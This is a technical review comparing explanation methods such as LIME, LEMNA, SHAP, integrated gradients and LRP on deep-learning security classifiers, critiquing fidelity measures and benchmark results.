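Guo and colleagues claim a tenfold reduction for both applications. The claim holds for three function finders, but the reduction is about eightfold for the one at O1 and 4.5-fold for the PDF classifier. They support the claim by comparing 0.1532 with 0.0196, which they call LIME's best result and LEMNA's worst. Both numbers come from the O1 row, but LIME's best result (0.1178) and LEMNA's worst (0.0264) are both for the PDF classifier.

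More seriously, they fitted a new surrogate for each test input and measured its error against the classifier only at that input, not on the altered copies around it. The test therefore measures how close a surrogate comes to being anchored, but a surrogate can match the classifier at one point and still fit the neighbourhood badly. The small detector shows how much the error at the input can differ from the error across the neighbourhood.

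| Surrogate for the small detector | Gap at the flagged file | Fidelity error over all eight masks |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's weighted sum | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Component B, which LEMNA would choose | 0 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average of components A and B | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| A constant 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |

Component B and the constant both score perfectly on the measure in the LEMNA paper, although the constant contains no explanation. LIME's surrogate does not score perfectly, even though it has half component B's error over the neighbourhood.

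A constant might also do well on the real classifiers. With two labels, a classifier gives the label it assigns a probability of at least 0.5, and an accurate network usually gives it a probability close to 1 (0.99 in the paper's introductory example). If the probabilities for all the detected starts lay between 0.98 and 1, a surrogate that always gave 0.99 would have an error of at most 0.01, about the same as LEMNA's at O0. The paper reports neither an R-squared nor the error of such a constant, either of which would have shown how much the surrogates had to predict.

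The errors in the table depend on which prediction they used. They write only that the fitted mixture produces an estimated probability, which could be the weighted average of the components or the output of the component chosen for the explanation. The description of the released code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, does not make clear which one LEMNA uses either. Errors as low as 0.01 suggest the chosen component, because the average would normally include components fitted to copies that the classifier labelled differently.

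If they did use the chosen component, some of LEMNA's advantage could come from the choice alone. Suppose each of six components had an independent, normally distributed error, typically as large as LIME's. Picking the component closest to the classifier's output would cut the root mean square error about fourfold, even though no component was better than LIME's surrogate. This is only an illustration, since real components are not independent, but a fourfold reduction is most of LEMNA's advantage on the PDF classifier.

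The errors also come from LEMNA's full model, not from the few features it lists, so they don't measure the fidelity of a short explanation. Guo and colleagues do not state how many features LIME's surrogate could use in this comparison.

### Three tests of the listed features

Guo and colleagues describe the approximation error as an initial estimate and follow it with tests of the features themselves. These tests are their best answer to the objections above, because they don't use the surrogate's predictions. Using only the list of top-ranked features, the researchers alter real inputs and run the target classifier on them. A good list can therefore do well whether or not the surrogate was anchored, and whichever component supplied its prediction.

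Each test produces one new input for every explained input:

- The deduction test nullifies the listed features. If they were the reason for the decision, the classifier should change its label.
- The augmentation test takes a random input with the opposite label and gives it the explained input's values for the listed features. The classifier should now give it the explained input's label.
- The synthetic test keeps the listed features and gives all the others random values. The classifier should keep the original label.

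Each test measures the positive classification rate (PCR), the share of new inputs that the classifier gives the same label as the input being explained. "Positive" means that the labels match, even if both are "harmless". A good explanation has a low PCR in the deduction test and a high PCR in the other two.

The same tests apply to the small detector if a score of 0.5 or more counts as malicious. The table gives the PCR for the flagged file, assuming each harmless file in the augmentation test is equally likely to be any of the six harmless masks.

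| Listed features | Deduction | Augmentation | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Download function | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Both functions | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One feature at random | 33% | 22% | 42% |

The deduction test gives the same result whether an explanation names only the download function or both functions. The detector flags a file only if both are present, so removing either one stops the alarm. The other two tests give different results, because adding the download function to a harmless file triggers an alarm only if the file can already launch programs.

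The results would reverse for a detector that raised an alarm when either function was present. A list with only the download function would pass the augmentation and synthetic tests but fail the deduction test, because the launch function would still trigger the alarm. The three tests together are therefore much more informative than any one alone.

The synthetic test also comes close to measuring relevance error. If inputs that share the listed features count as equivalent, the relevance error is 100% minus the synthetic PCR. But the neighbourhood is much wider than in Koriche and colleagues' main experiments, because giving a byte a random value almost always changes it.

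### Fidelity against brevity

Guo and colleagues ran the tests with lists of 5 to 35 bytes for the function finders and 5 to 75 features for the PDF classifier. Their curves of PCR against the number of features show how much a longer explanation adds.

The PCR in the deduction test is 100% by definition when no bytes are removed. Removing LEMNA's top five bytes out of 200 lowers it to 25% or less. At O0, removing 25 bytes lowers it to 5.79%, and removing 35 brings it almost to zero. On average, each of the first five bytes therefore lowers the PCR by at least 15 percentage points, and at O0 each of the next twenty lowers it by less than one.

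The synthetic test has a similar pattern. The classifiers gave the original label in 85% to 90% of cases with five features kept, and in 98.04% with 25 bytes kept at O0. Using five features instead of 25 therefore lowers this rate by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. In the augmentation test, five features changed the label of 75% of the PDF files, and 25 bytes changed the label in 93.94% of cases at O0.

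The synthetic result is impressive for the function finder. The O0 network's error rates imply that only about one byte in 500 is a function start, so the network would rarely label a given position in a random sequence as a function start. Evidently, a few bytes from the explained sequence can produce that label even when the other bytes are random.

The result also bears on the earlier puzzle about LEMNA's limit of 0.0001 on the jumps between weights. If the program had picked five bytes arbitrarily from many with tied weights, they would probably have done little better than random bytes, so its ranking was probably more selective.

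LEMNA outperformed LIME and random selection by a wide margin in all three tests for every classifier. On the PDF classifier, LIME's features did no better than random ones. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sparse feature lists, which make the decision boundary less smooth.

Yet LIME has its lowest approximation error on the PDF classifier. By that measure, it explained PDF files better than function starts, but it failed on PDF files in the feature tests. A low approximation error is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right features, and the PCR is a better measure of LEMNA's advantage.

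The LEMNA paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates. In their NeurIPS paper on mixtures with elastic nets, Guo and colleagues report the network's mean probability for the correct label, with 95% confidence intervals, for a test on image segments. For handwritten digits, the mean was 99.89% with the mixture's explanations and 99.84% with LIME's, and the intervals overlap. For clothing, the means were 97.59% and 93.49%, and the intervals do not overlap. So a mixture's advantage over LIME can be negligible on one classifier and clear on another. The margins in LEMNA's tests are too wide to be chance, given the thousands of test inputs, but they come from only two applications.

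### Inputs unlike real programs

The altered inputs in these tests can be very unlike anything the classifier met in training. For example, a sequence with five bytes from a real program and 195 random ones is not working code. In the NeurIPS paper, Guo and colleagues made images by giving high values to the 50 most important pixels and random values to the rest. The networks assigned about half of these images to the intended class, although they looked like noise. This shows which pixels the networks react to, but the networks may not depend on the same pixels to the same degree in ordinary pictures.

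Nullifying has a related problem in machine code. If it means setting a byte to 0, it changes nothing when the byte is already 00, as some bytes in real instructions are. For example, the padding instruction 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00 ends in four such bytes, which would appear unimportant in the deduction test even if the network relied on them. The synthetic test avoids this problem by filling the other positions with random values instead of zeros, so it is a useful check on the deduction test.

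### Harder baselines than random selection

Random selection is easy to beat when the relevant features are in a predictable place. In the published examples, the bytes that LEMNA marks all lie within a few positions of the detected function start. Five bytes drawn at random from 200 have only a 12% chance of including any of the five nearest to that start. Always choosing the five nearest bytes would be a much harder baseline to beat, and it would need no surrogate and no queries to the classifier. It might do very well at O0, where 95% of functions begin with the same three bytes. Guo and colleagues did not test this baseline, so their results do not show how much LEMNA adds to knowing that nearby bytes matter.

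For the PDF classifier, the paper prints four explanations, one for each kind of correct and incorrect verdict, and all four list the same five features in different orders. If the explanations for most files list those five features, an analyst could use the same list for every file without fitting a surrogate. Comparing LEMNA's explanations with a fixed list of the features that best separate malicious from harmless files in the training data would have shown whether the explanations are specific to each file.

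In one of these examples, a malicious file, three of the five listed features are already 0. Nullifying cannot change them, so the regression could not have estimated their weights from nullified copies of that file alone. The deduction test would also change only two features while appearing to remove five. Guo and colleagues must have either altered the features in some other way or used other files as well.

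The released program for PDF files does use other files to fit the surrogate. According to *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, these can be the test files, and the program prints the root mean square error when the fit is complete. If the published PDF error came from such a fit, it was measured on files that the surrogate had already used, an advantage LIME would not have had. The paper describes fitting one surrogate per input, which makes this less likely, but three zeros in an explanation are hard to reconcile with that description.

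### Mixture or fused lasso?

LEMNA differs from LIME in its mixture and its fused lasso, and the tests ought to show which of them helps. The closest they come is a sensitivity test on the O0 network, in which Guo and colleagues changed one setting at a time. The table gives the results with 25 listed features.

| Copies | Components K | Limit S | Approximation error | Deduction PCR | Augmentation PCR | Synthetic PCR |
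|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 5.79% | 93.94% | 98.04% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 | 5.94% | 94.32% | 98.18% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 5.80% | 93.71% | 97.89% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 5.83% | 93.21% | 97.73% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that LEMNA is not sensitive to its settings, and report that many other configurations led to the same conclusions. They are right within the range shown, where no PCR changes by more than 0.73 percentage points. With 300 copies, the approximation error is 16% higher but the augmentation and synthetic results are slightly better, which is another sign that the two kinds of measurement don't improve together.

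However, the range is too narrow to show what either part contributes. Four components still form a mixture, and a limit of 0.001 is still tight. If four components do as well as six, two or even one might too. The paper and its appendices report no run with K = 1, which would be a single regression with a fused lasso, and no run on the function finders with the constraint switched off.

Loosening S tenfold raised the approximation error by 12%, which hints slightly that the constraint is useful. In a single regression, a looser limit can never worsen the best fit to the altered copies, so a higher error at the explained input could mean that the weights had begun to overfit the copies. But the increase is only 0.0012, and EM can stop at different solutions from one run to the next, so the difference may be noise.

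The PDF classifier provides better evidence about the fused lasso. With S at 10,000, the constraint has practically no effect there, so it cannot explain why LEMNA had a much lower error than LIME and found much better features. The mixture may explain this, but LIME also weights copies by distance and selects features differently, and the zeros in the published explanations make it unclear whether both methods used the same copies. For the function finders, the fused lasso and the mixture were both active, so the gain could come from either or both.

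Running LEMNA on the same copies with one component and with six, each with and without the fused lasso, would separate the effect of the number of components from the effect of the fused lasso. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, the 2019 comparison, does not separate them, because its reimplementation uses three components for every classifier.

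## How do surrogates compare with other explainers on security classifiers?

The LEMNA paper compared LEMNA only with other black-box methods, which send inputs to a classifier and record its outputs. White-box methods also use the network's weights or gradients. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Alexander Warnecke and three co-authors ran the same tests on three methods of each kind, none of them their own, using four security classifiers.

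### Three white-box methods

Simple gradients measure how fast the classifier's output changes at the explained input as each feature changes. Integrated gradients (IG) average these rates along a straight line from a neutral input x′, often all zeros, to the explained input x, and multiply each average by the distance the feature has moved:

ri = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the features.

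The third black-box method, after LIME and LEMNA, was SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the input, but it weights the copies so that each feature's coefficient approximates that feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

The small detector shows why averaging the gradients helps. Its formula, 0.8·z1·z2, also accepts values between 0 and 1, so it has gradients. At the flagged file, the gradient is 0.8 for each function and 0 for the company name. Along the line from (0,0,0) to the file, the gradient for each function rises steadily from 0 to 0.8, so IG gives each function the average, 0.4, and the contributions add up to the score. If the detector instead raised an alarm when either function was present, its score would be 0.8·(z1 + z2 − z1·z2). With both present, removing one wouldn't change the score, so both gradients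 would be 0. A simple gradient explanation would then give every feature 0, while IG would still give each function 0.4.

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published classifiers:

| Classifier | Task | Input | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | thousands of on/off features | feed-forward | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF malware | 135 on/off features | feed-forward | 99.4% |
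| DAMD | Android malware | up to about half a million bytecode instructions | convolutional | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | vulnerable C and C++ code | 50 tokens of source code | recurrent | 90.8% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in its input. Mimicus+ follows the PDF classifier in the LEMNA paper but has two hidden layers of 200 units instead of three smaller ones. VulDeePecker is a recurrent network that takes code as input. Guo and colleagues designed the fused lasso for this kind of classifier.

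### Descriptive accuracy

Warnecke and colleagues measure fidelity by descriptive accuracy. They remove the k features that an explanation ranks highest and record the score the classifier still gives to its original class c:

DAk(x, f) = f(x | x1 = 0, …, xk = 0)c

The features are numbered by relevance. This is LEMNA's deduction test with scores instead of labels, so a low value is good. To remove a feature, the researchers set it to zero in Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced it with a do-nothing instruction in DAMD, and replaced the token with a vector of zeros in VulDeePecker.

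They summarise each method by the area under its curve as k grows. For the small detector's flagged file, an explanation that ranks the two functions first lowers the score from 0.8 to 0 in one step, so its area, averaged over k from 0 to 3, is 0.13. An explanation that ranked the company name first would leave the score at 0.8 after the first step and have an area of 0.40.

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
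|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| IG | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 |

LIME did better than LEMNA on all four classifiers. The result for PDF files contradicts the LEMNA paper, in which LIME's features did no better than random ones. Warnecke and colleagues fitted LEMNA with three components instead of six, but this probably does not explain the difference, because Guo and colleagues had found that four did almost as well as six. The two groups may have set up LIME differently.

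The result for VulDeePecker counts against LEMNA just as much. LEMNA's area was a third larger than LIME's, even though code tokens have a meaningful order and the network is recurrent. LIME had the smallest area of all six methods, though IG's was only 0.003 larger.

On DAMD, all three black-box methods had areas above 0.9, so removing their top-ranked instructions hardly changed the classification. This is unsurprising, because LIME and LEMNA each fitted their weights to only 500 altered copies of an app that can contain hundreds of thousands of instructions. IG and LRP, which do not have to estimate each weight from a sample, had areas close to 0.5.

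IG had the lowest average area across the four classifiers, at 0.431, followed by LRP at 0.454. LIME averaged 0.582, lower than the 0.600 for simple gradients, but only because gradients did so badly on VulDeePecker. Warnecke and colleagues' conclusion that white-box methods rank higher on every criterion is therefore slightly too strong.

### Descriptive sparsity

To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale an explanation's weights to lie between −1 and 1 and draw a histogram h of them, normalised so that its total is 1. The mass around zero (MAZ) is the share of weights within a distance r of zero:

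MAZ(r) = ∫ h(x) dx, from x = −r to x = r, for r between 0 and 1

The curve rises early if most weights are close to zero, so a larger area under it means a sparser explanation. Apart from rounding in the histogram, the area equals 1 minus the average absolute value of the scaled weights. For the small detector, the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0) scale to (1, 1, 0), so the area is 1/3. Three equal weights scale to (1, 1, 1), so the area is 0.

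| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.833 | 0.745 |
| LEMNA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.416 |
| SHAP | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.813 |
| Gradients | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.949 | 0.816 |
| IG | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.839 |
| LRP | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.964 | 0.827 |

LEMNA's 0.416 on VulDeePecker means the average token's weight was 58% of the largest, compared with 16% for IG. Warnecke and colleagues attribute LEMNA's high average to the fused lasso. They also counted the instructions above the same relevance threshold in explanations of one malicious Android app, and found that an analyst would have 14 to examine with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA.

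Unlike a sparsity budget, descriptive sparsity takes every weight into account, including those an analyst never reads. An analyst who reads only the top ten features loses little from a dense tail, provided the ranking at the top is clear. The measure also depends heavily on the largest weight. The LEMNA explanation in *SoK* that put almost all its weight on a feature with a value of zero would score close to 1. For this reason, Warnecke and colleagues require good results on both measures.

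### Blank explanations, speed and other criteria

In their terms, an explainer is complete if it gives a meaningful explanation for every possible input. Black-box methods can fail this requirement because they learn from differences between the classifier's outputs. Suppose the small detector passes a harmless file that can download but not launch programs. Removing features from this file never raises its score above 0, so every altered copy gets the same output and LIME's weights are all zero.

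The same thing happened with real malware detectors. Warnecke and colleagues found that a black-box method could sometimes explain a verdict if as few as 5% of the altered copies got the opposite label, but only 31% of the harmless apps in Drebin+ reached that share. A few features make an app look malicious, and removing other features from a harmless app rarely produces them. The problem mainly affects harmless verdicts, because removing features from detected malware often changes the label. An analyst who wants to know why a detector missed a malicious file may therefore get a blank explanation.

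White-box methods usually avoid this because they calculate relevance directly from the network, but access to the weights doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, IG would also return three zeros for the harmless file above if the neutral input were all zeros.

The other criteria are stability, efficiency and robustness. Stability is the average overlap between the top-ranked features in repeated runs on the same input. An explainer is efficient if it produces explanations without delaying the analyst. The table gives averages over the four classifiers.

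| Explainer | Area for descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Area for sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

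LEMNA's average time comes mostly from DAMD, where an explanation took over 11 minutes on average and the longest took about an hour. On the PDF classifier, LEMNA took 2.6 seconds, about 90 times as long as LIME. These times exclude creating the altered copies and running the classifier on them, so the real gap between black-box and white-box methods is wider.

An explanation method is robust if an attacker cannot separate its explanations from the classifier's predictions. Warnecke and colleagues concluded from published attacks, without running their own tests, that none of the six methods is robust. In one attack on LIME and SHAP, the classifier is built to detect the altered copies of an input, which look unlike real inputs, and pass them to a different model. The explanation then describes a model that is never used on real inputs. LEMNA also relies on altered copies, so the same attack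 should work against it.

Their advice is to use IG or LRP for security classifiers, and LIME if the weights are unavailable.

### Intrusion detectors

Wei and colleagues used descriptive accuracy to compare their own explainer, xNIDS, with five of these methods on four network intrusion detectors. Kitsune and AE-IDS use autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input, while ODDS and RNN-IDS use recurrent networks. For malicious traffic, the researchers set the top-ranked features to zero. Zeroing features rarely makes harmless traffic look like an attack, so for harmless samples they replaced those features' values with values from the nearest malicious sample.

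Depending on the detector, 2.8% to 8.4% of harmless samples became anomalous with zeros, compared with 21.8% to 28.1% with copied values. Most harmless samples still kept their label, so testing an explanation on them is less informative than testing it on attacks.

The table gives the area under the curve for up to ten altered features, where lower is better.

| Explainer | Kitsune | ODDS | RNN-IDS | AE-IDS |
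|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNIDS | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.430 | 0.331 |
| LRP | 0.409 | 0.427 | 0.507 | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.509 | 0.531 | 0.770 | 0.521 |
| IG | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.690 | 0.623 |
| LEMNA | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.525 | 0.748 |
| SHAP | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.593 |

LEMNA came last on three detectors but beat LIME, SHAP and IG on RNN-IDS. The training data cannot explain the difference, because RNN-IDS and AE-IDS learned from the same data set. The recurrent network alone doesn't explain it either, because ODDS is also recurrent and LEMNA had its worst result there.

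The table also shows that access to the weights does not always produce better explanations. LIME had a lower area than IG on three of the four detectors, and xNIDS, which fits a weighted sum to the detector's outputs, had an area 15% to 24% lower than LRP's. However, Wei and colleagues both developed xNIDS and ran the comparison, and they searched for the settings that gave the best results. xNIDS also used the detectors' own feature groups, which an outsider might not know. They credit the sparse group lasso for its success, but xNIDS also samples earlier packets, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

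### Removing whole functions

Long programs have far too many features for the number of altered copies that black-box methods use. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of features by treating each function in a program as one feature. An explainer then nullifies a whole function at a time, and the analyst sees results for units of code that make sense. For DAMD, this cut LIME's running time by 90% and LEMNA's by 99%.

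The comparison covers six explainers on DAMD, VulDeePecker and DR-VGG, a convolutional detector of Windows malware. It uses model prediction drop, which is how far the risk score falls when parts of harmless samples replace the k top-ranked components. A larger drop is better. Components are functions in the two malware detectors (k = 25) and tokens in VulDeePecker (k = 10). DeepLIFT, a white-box method related to LRP, compares the network's activity on the explained input with its activity on a reference input.

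| Explainer | DAMD | DR-VGG | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.119 | 0.073 | 0.345 |
| LEMNA | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.248 |
| SHAP | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.486 |
| Gradients | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.355 |
| IG | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.395 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.118 | 0.086 | 0.550 |

LIME came close to IG on DAMD, though it had been far behind in the test on single instructions. The comparison between the two tests is only suggestive, because He, Lou and colleagues trained DAMD on newer apps, used 1,000 altered copies instead of 500 and removed features differently. All the drops on the two malware detectors are small, perhaps because a typical Android app has around 10,000 functions and replacing 25 of them leaves plenty of evidence for the classification.

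LEMNA beat LIME only on DR-VGG, by 0.005. Including the results of Warnecke, Wei and their colleagues, LEMNA beat LIME in two of eleven comparisons. The comparisons are not all independent, since DAMD and VulDeePecker each appear twice. None of the eleven used a classifier that finds function starts, the task on which LEMNA had its largest reported advantage in approximation error. That advantage may be real, but the later results give no reason to expect it on security classifiers in general.

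FINER outperformed all single explainers. It retrains the classifier, then combines several explainers, giving more weight to those that do best on the given file. On the retrained classifiers, the combination of all six produced drops of 0.178, 0.208 and 0.592, without lowering classification accuracy.

Part of this improvement follows from the method's design. During retraining, He, Lou and colleagues replace the top-ranked parts of known malware and train the classifier to label the result harmless, which directly increases the drop they measure afterwards. The combination also weights the explainers by their drop on the explained file, so the method uses the same score to build the explanation and to evaluate it.

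A separate test avoids this circularity by comparing the explainers' rankings with labels that experts had given to the malicious functions in 13 files from three pieces of Windows malware. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious function ranks above a harmless one. On average, FINER's area was 44% higher than that of IG on the original DR-VGG, and 18% higher than that of DeepReflect, an earlier tool for locating malicious functions. The test did not include LIME or LEMNA on their own, and three pieces of malware are a narrow basis for a general claim.

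### When random features win

All these comparisons assume that removing important features changes the classifier's output more than removing unimportant ones. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail. In a piece of code that VulDeePecker scored as certain to be vulnerable, removing the 20% of words that simple gradients or IG ranked highest lowered the score by about 72 percentage points, while removing a random 20% lowered it by 88.

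They call this random dominance and suspect that it happens because the altered inputs are too unlike the training data. On a set of small photographs, a program for detecting unusual inputs flagged 10% of the originals, 64% of the images with important features removed, and almost all of the images that kept only those features. A classifier's output may change because such an image is unusual, no matter which features are missing. The problem was milder on security classifiers but still appeared on DAMD and VulDeePecker. It does not affect every classifier, since random selection did clearly worse than LEMNA in LEMNA's own tests. The score tables of Warnecke, Wei and their colleagues omit random selection, so a reader cannot tell how much of each drop came from choosing the right features.

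He, Chen and colleagues propose three tests that do not remove anything. Two of them use a backdoor, a hidden rule trained into a classifier so that a certain pattern, the trigger, always produces a chosen label.

- In the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, they train the backdoor gradually and save the classifier at intervals. As the trigger gains influence, a faithful explanation should include more of it.
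- In the partial-trigger test, the classifier stays the same and they add 10% of the trigger to the input, then 20%, and so on up to all of it.
- The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. As ordinary training settles down, the explanation should change less from one saved version to the next.

In each case they compute the correlation between the classifier's trend P and the explanation's trend S:

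ρ(P, S) = cov(P, S) / (σP·σS)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. For the backdoor tests, P is the probability of the chosen label and S is the share of the trigger among the top 10% of features. A correlation near 1 is good.

The researchers applied the tests to ten explainers, including LIME and SHAP but not LEMNA. For the PDF classifier, the trigger combined four features that never occurred together in the original files. Simple gradients did best there, with an average correlation of 0.66 over the three tests, followed by a smoothed version of IG with 0.63. On VulDeePecker, plain IG did best with 0.45, and the smoothed version had 0.30. Black-box methods generally did worse than white-box methods on sequence classifiers, including both code classifiers.

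These results are useful because He, Chen and colleagues did not invent any of the explainers they tested. But they count a correlation of 0.45 as small, so even the best method followed VulDeePecker's trends only loosely. The backdoor tests measure whether an explainer can find a planted pattern in a modified classifier, which may be easier or harder than explaining an ordinary verdict. These tests require control over training, so a customer who can only query a detector cannot run them.

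### Why the rankings disagree

Several of these studies use VulDeePecker, and the explainers rank differently from one study to another. The table ranks the six explainers from best to worst in each of two studies. The two research groups used the same network design and data set.

| Rank | Warnecke and colleagues: area under the curve, lower is better | He, Lou and colleagues: drop after ten tokens, higher is better |
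|---|---|---|
| 1 | LIME, 0.571 | DeepLIFT, 0.550 |
| 2 | IG, 0.574 | SHAP, 0.486 |
| 3 | LRP, 0.625 | IG, 0.395 |
| 4 | LEMNA, 0.764 | Gradients, 0.355 |
| 5 | Gradients, 0.856 | LIME, 0.345 |
| 6 | SHAP, 0.869 | LEMNA, 0.248 |

LIME falls from first to fifth and SHAP rises from last to second, partly because the two groups implemented the methods differently. For example, they used different algorithms to approximate SHAP's averages and different numbers of altered copies for LIME.

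They also removed tokens differently. One group replaced them with zeros, and the other with material from safe code. This choice can change a ranking, as the small detector shows. Suppose 90% of harmless programs can download files, the other 10% can launch programs, and none can do both. Setting either function to zero lowers the flagged file's score from 0.8 to 0, so the two functions tie. If the download function's value comes from a random harmless program instead, it usually stays on, and the average score falls only to 0.72. Replacing the launch function's value in the same way lowers the average to 0.08. A test with replacements would therefore give a higher score to an explanation that ranks the launch function first, while a test with zeros would score both rankings equally. An explainer may also have an advantage if it uses the same neutral value as the test, as IG does when both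 use zeros.

Which explainer does best also depends on the measure. The area under a curve depends on the whole ranking, whereas the drop after ten tokens depends only on the top ten. On PDF classifiers, IG had the best descriptive accuracy in the study by Warnecke and colleagues but did poorly in the trend tests, where simple gradients came first. Both results can be correct, because descriptive accuracy measures the effect of removing features, while the trend tests measure how well an explanation tracks a planted trigger.

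A security team therefore cannot choose an explainer from a published ranking alone. It would learn more by running several explainers on its own classifier, with random selection as a baseline and replacement values that could occur in real files.

### When the weights are unavailable

White-box methods are the natural choice for a company that explains its own neural network. Abdallah (2025) considers them more reliable for intrusion detection because they work directly on the model, without an approximation. However, LIME often beat IG on Wei and colleagues' detectors, which is a reason for caution about that argument.

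An auditor of a commercial product, or a customer who sends files to a remote detection service, has no access to the model's weights. Some classifiers have no gradients, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In these cases black-box methods are the only direct option, and among the established ones, LIME has a better record than LEMNA.

Warnecke and colleagues also tested model stealing. They trained new networks to imitate the outputs of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, then explained the imitations with LRP. A stolen network is also a surrogate, but it covers all inputs and is as complex as the original. The top ten features in the LRP explanations of the stolen and original networks overlapped by about 70% for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. The researchers consider this better than the black-box methods, but overlap with LRP is not the same as fidelity, and they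 report no descriptive accuracy for the stolen networks. The method also needs very many queries, which a commercial service may limit or forbid.

Newer black-box methods are designed to use their queries better. *PhilaeX* (Lu and Thing, 2022) replaces LIME's random changes with a search. It first looks for a small set of features that brings the classifier close to 50% confidence, then adds features that push the classifier towards its actual verdict. The weights come from a ridge regression on the selected features. Lu and Thing report higher fidelity than LIME and SHAP on malware classifiers, but they too were testing their own method.

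One of their Android detectors used BERT, a language model from 2018. The neural networks in the other security comparisons were feed-forward, convolutional or recurrent networks or autoencoders, so their scores are weak evidence about detectors built on today's much larger language models. The aims of explanation research are also changing. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a framework for explaining alerts in terms that match what analysts already know about attacks. Removal tests cannot measure this match, because they check only whether the classifier reacts to the listed features.

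## How much depends on the sampled neighbourhood?

On VulDeePecker, the choice between zeros and safe code as replacements may have helped change the explainers' ranking. Fitting a surrogate involves a similar choice before any test begins, because the input can be altered in different ways to make the copies that form its neighbourhood. A different neighbourhood can change both the surrogate's fidelity score and the features in its explanation, even if the classifier and the explained input stay the same.

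### Kernel width

LIME's kernel width σ sets how fast an altered copy loses weight as it moves away from the original. For on/off features, Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give a simple way to picture this. Weighting random masks by distance is equivalent to counting all masks equally but drawing them so that each feature independently stays on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

In the small detector, the best weight for each function is then 0.8·p.

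| Kernel width σ | Chance that a feature stays on | Weight of each function | R² | Share of total weight on the unaltered file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 99.99997% |

As the kernel narrows, the weights approach 0.8, which is how far the flagged file's score falls when it loses one function.

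The kernel width can also decide which features an explanation includes. Suppose a detector gives 0.5 when the two functions appear together and adds 0.3 for a company name. With a very wide kernel, each function gets a weight of 0.25 and the company name gets 0.3, so a one-feature explanation contains the company name. At σ = 0.5, each function gets 0.49, so the explanation contains a function instead.

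Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe problems with both very wide and very narrow kernels. With a very wide kernel, one simple model has to approximate the whole classifier. With a very narrow one, only copies of the input that keep every feature affect the fit, so the best fit is a constant.

Their main result concerns tables of numbers, where a relevant feature can vanish at a width between these extremes. LIME's version for tables divides each numerical feature into bins, four by default. The surrogate's on/off feature is on when a copy falls into the same bin as the explained value. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the surrogate's weights for a classifier that is itself a weighted sum. If aj is the classifier's weight for feature j, their formula amounts to

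βj = aj · (average value inside the bin − average value outside it)

where both averages use the distance weights. A feature that the classifier ignores has aj = 0 and correctly gets no weight. But the bracket can also be zero, and then the surrogate drops a feature that matters.

This happens when the weighted average of all the copies lies exactly at the bin's midpoint m. The weighted average lies between the feature's overall mean μ and the explained value x, and it moves towards x as the kernel narrows. If m also lies between μ and x, the feature vanishes at one particular width ν, given by

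ν² = s²·(x − m) / (m − μ)

where s is the feature's standard deviation. (Their kernel is exp(−D²/2ν²), so ν is on a slightly different scale from σ.) For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third of four bins runs from 0 to 0.67. An explained value of 0.5 falls in that bin, and the feature disappears from the explanation at a width of about 0.69.

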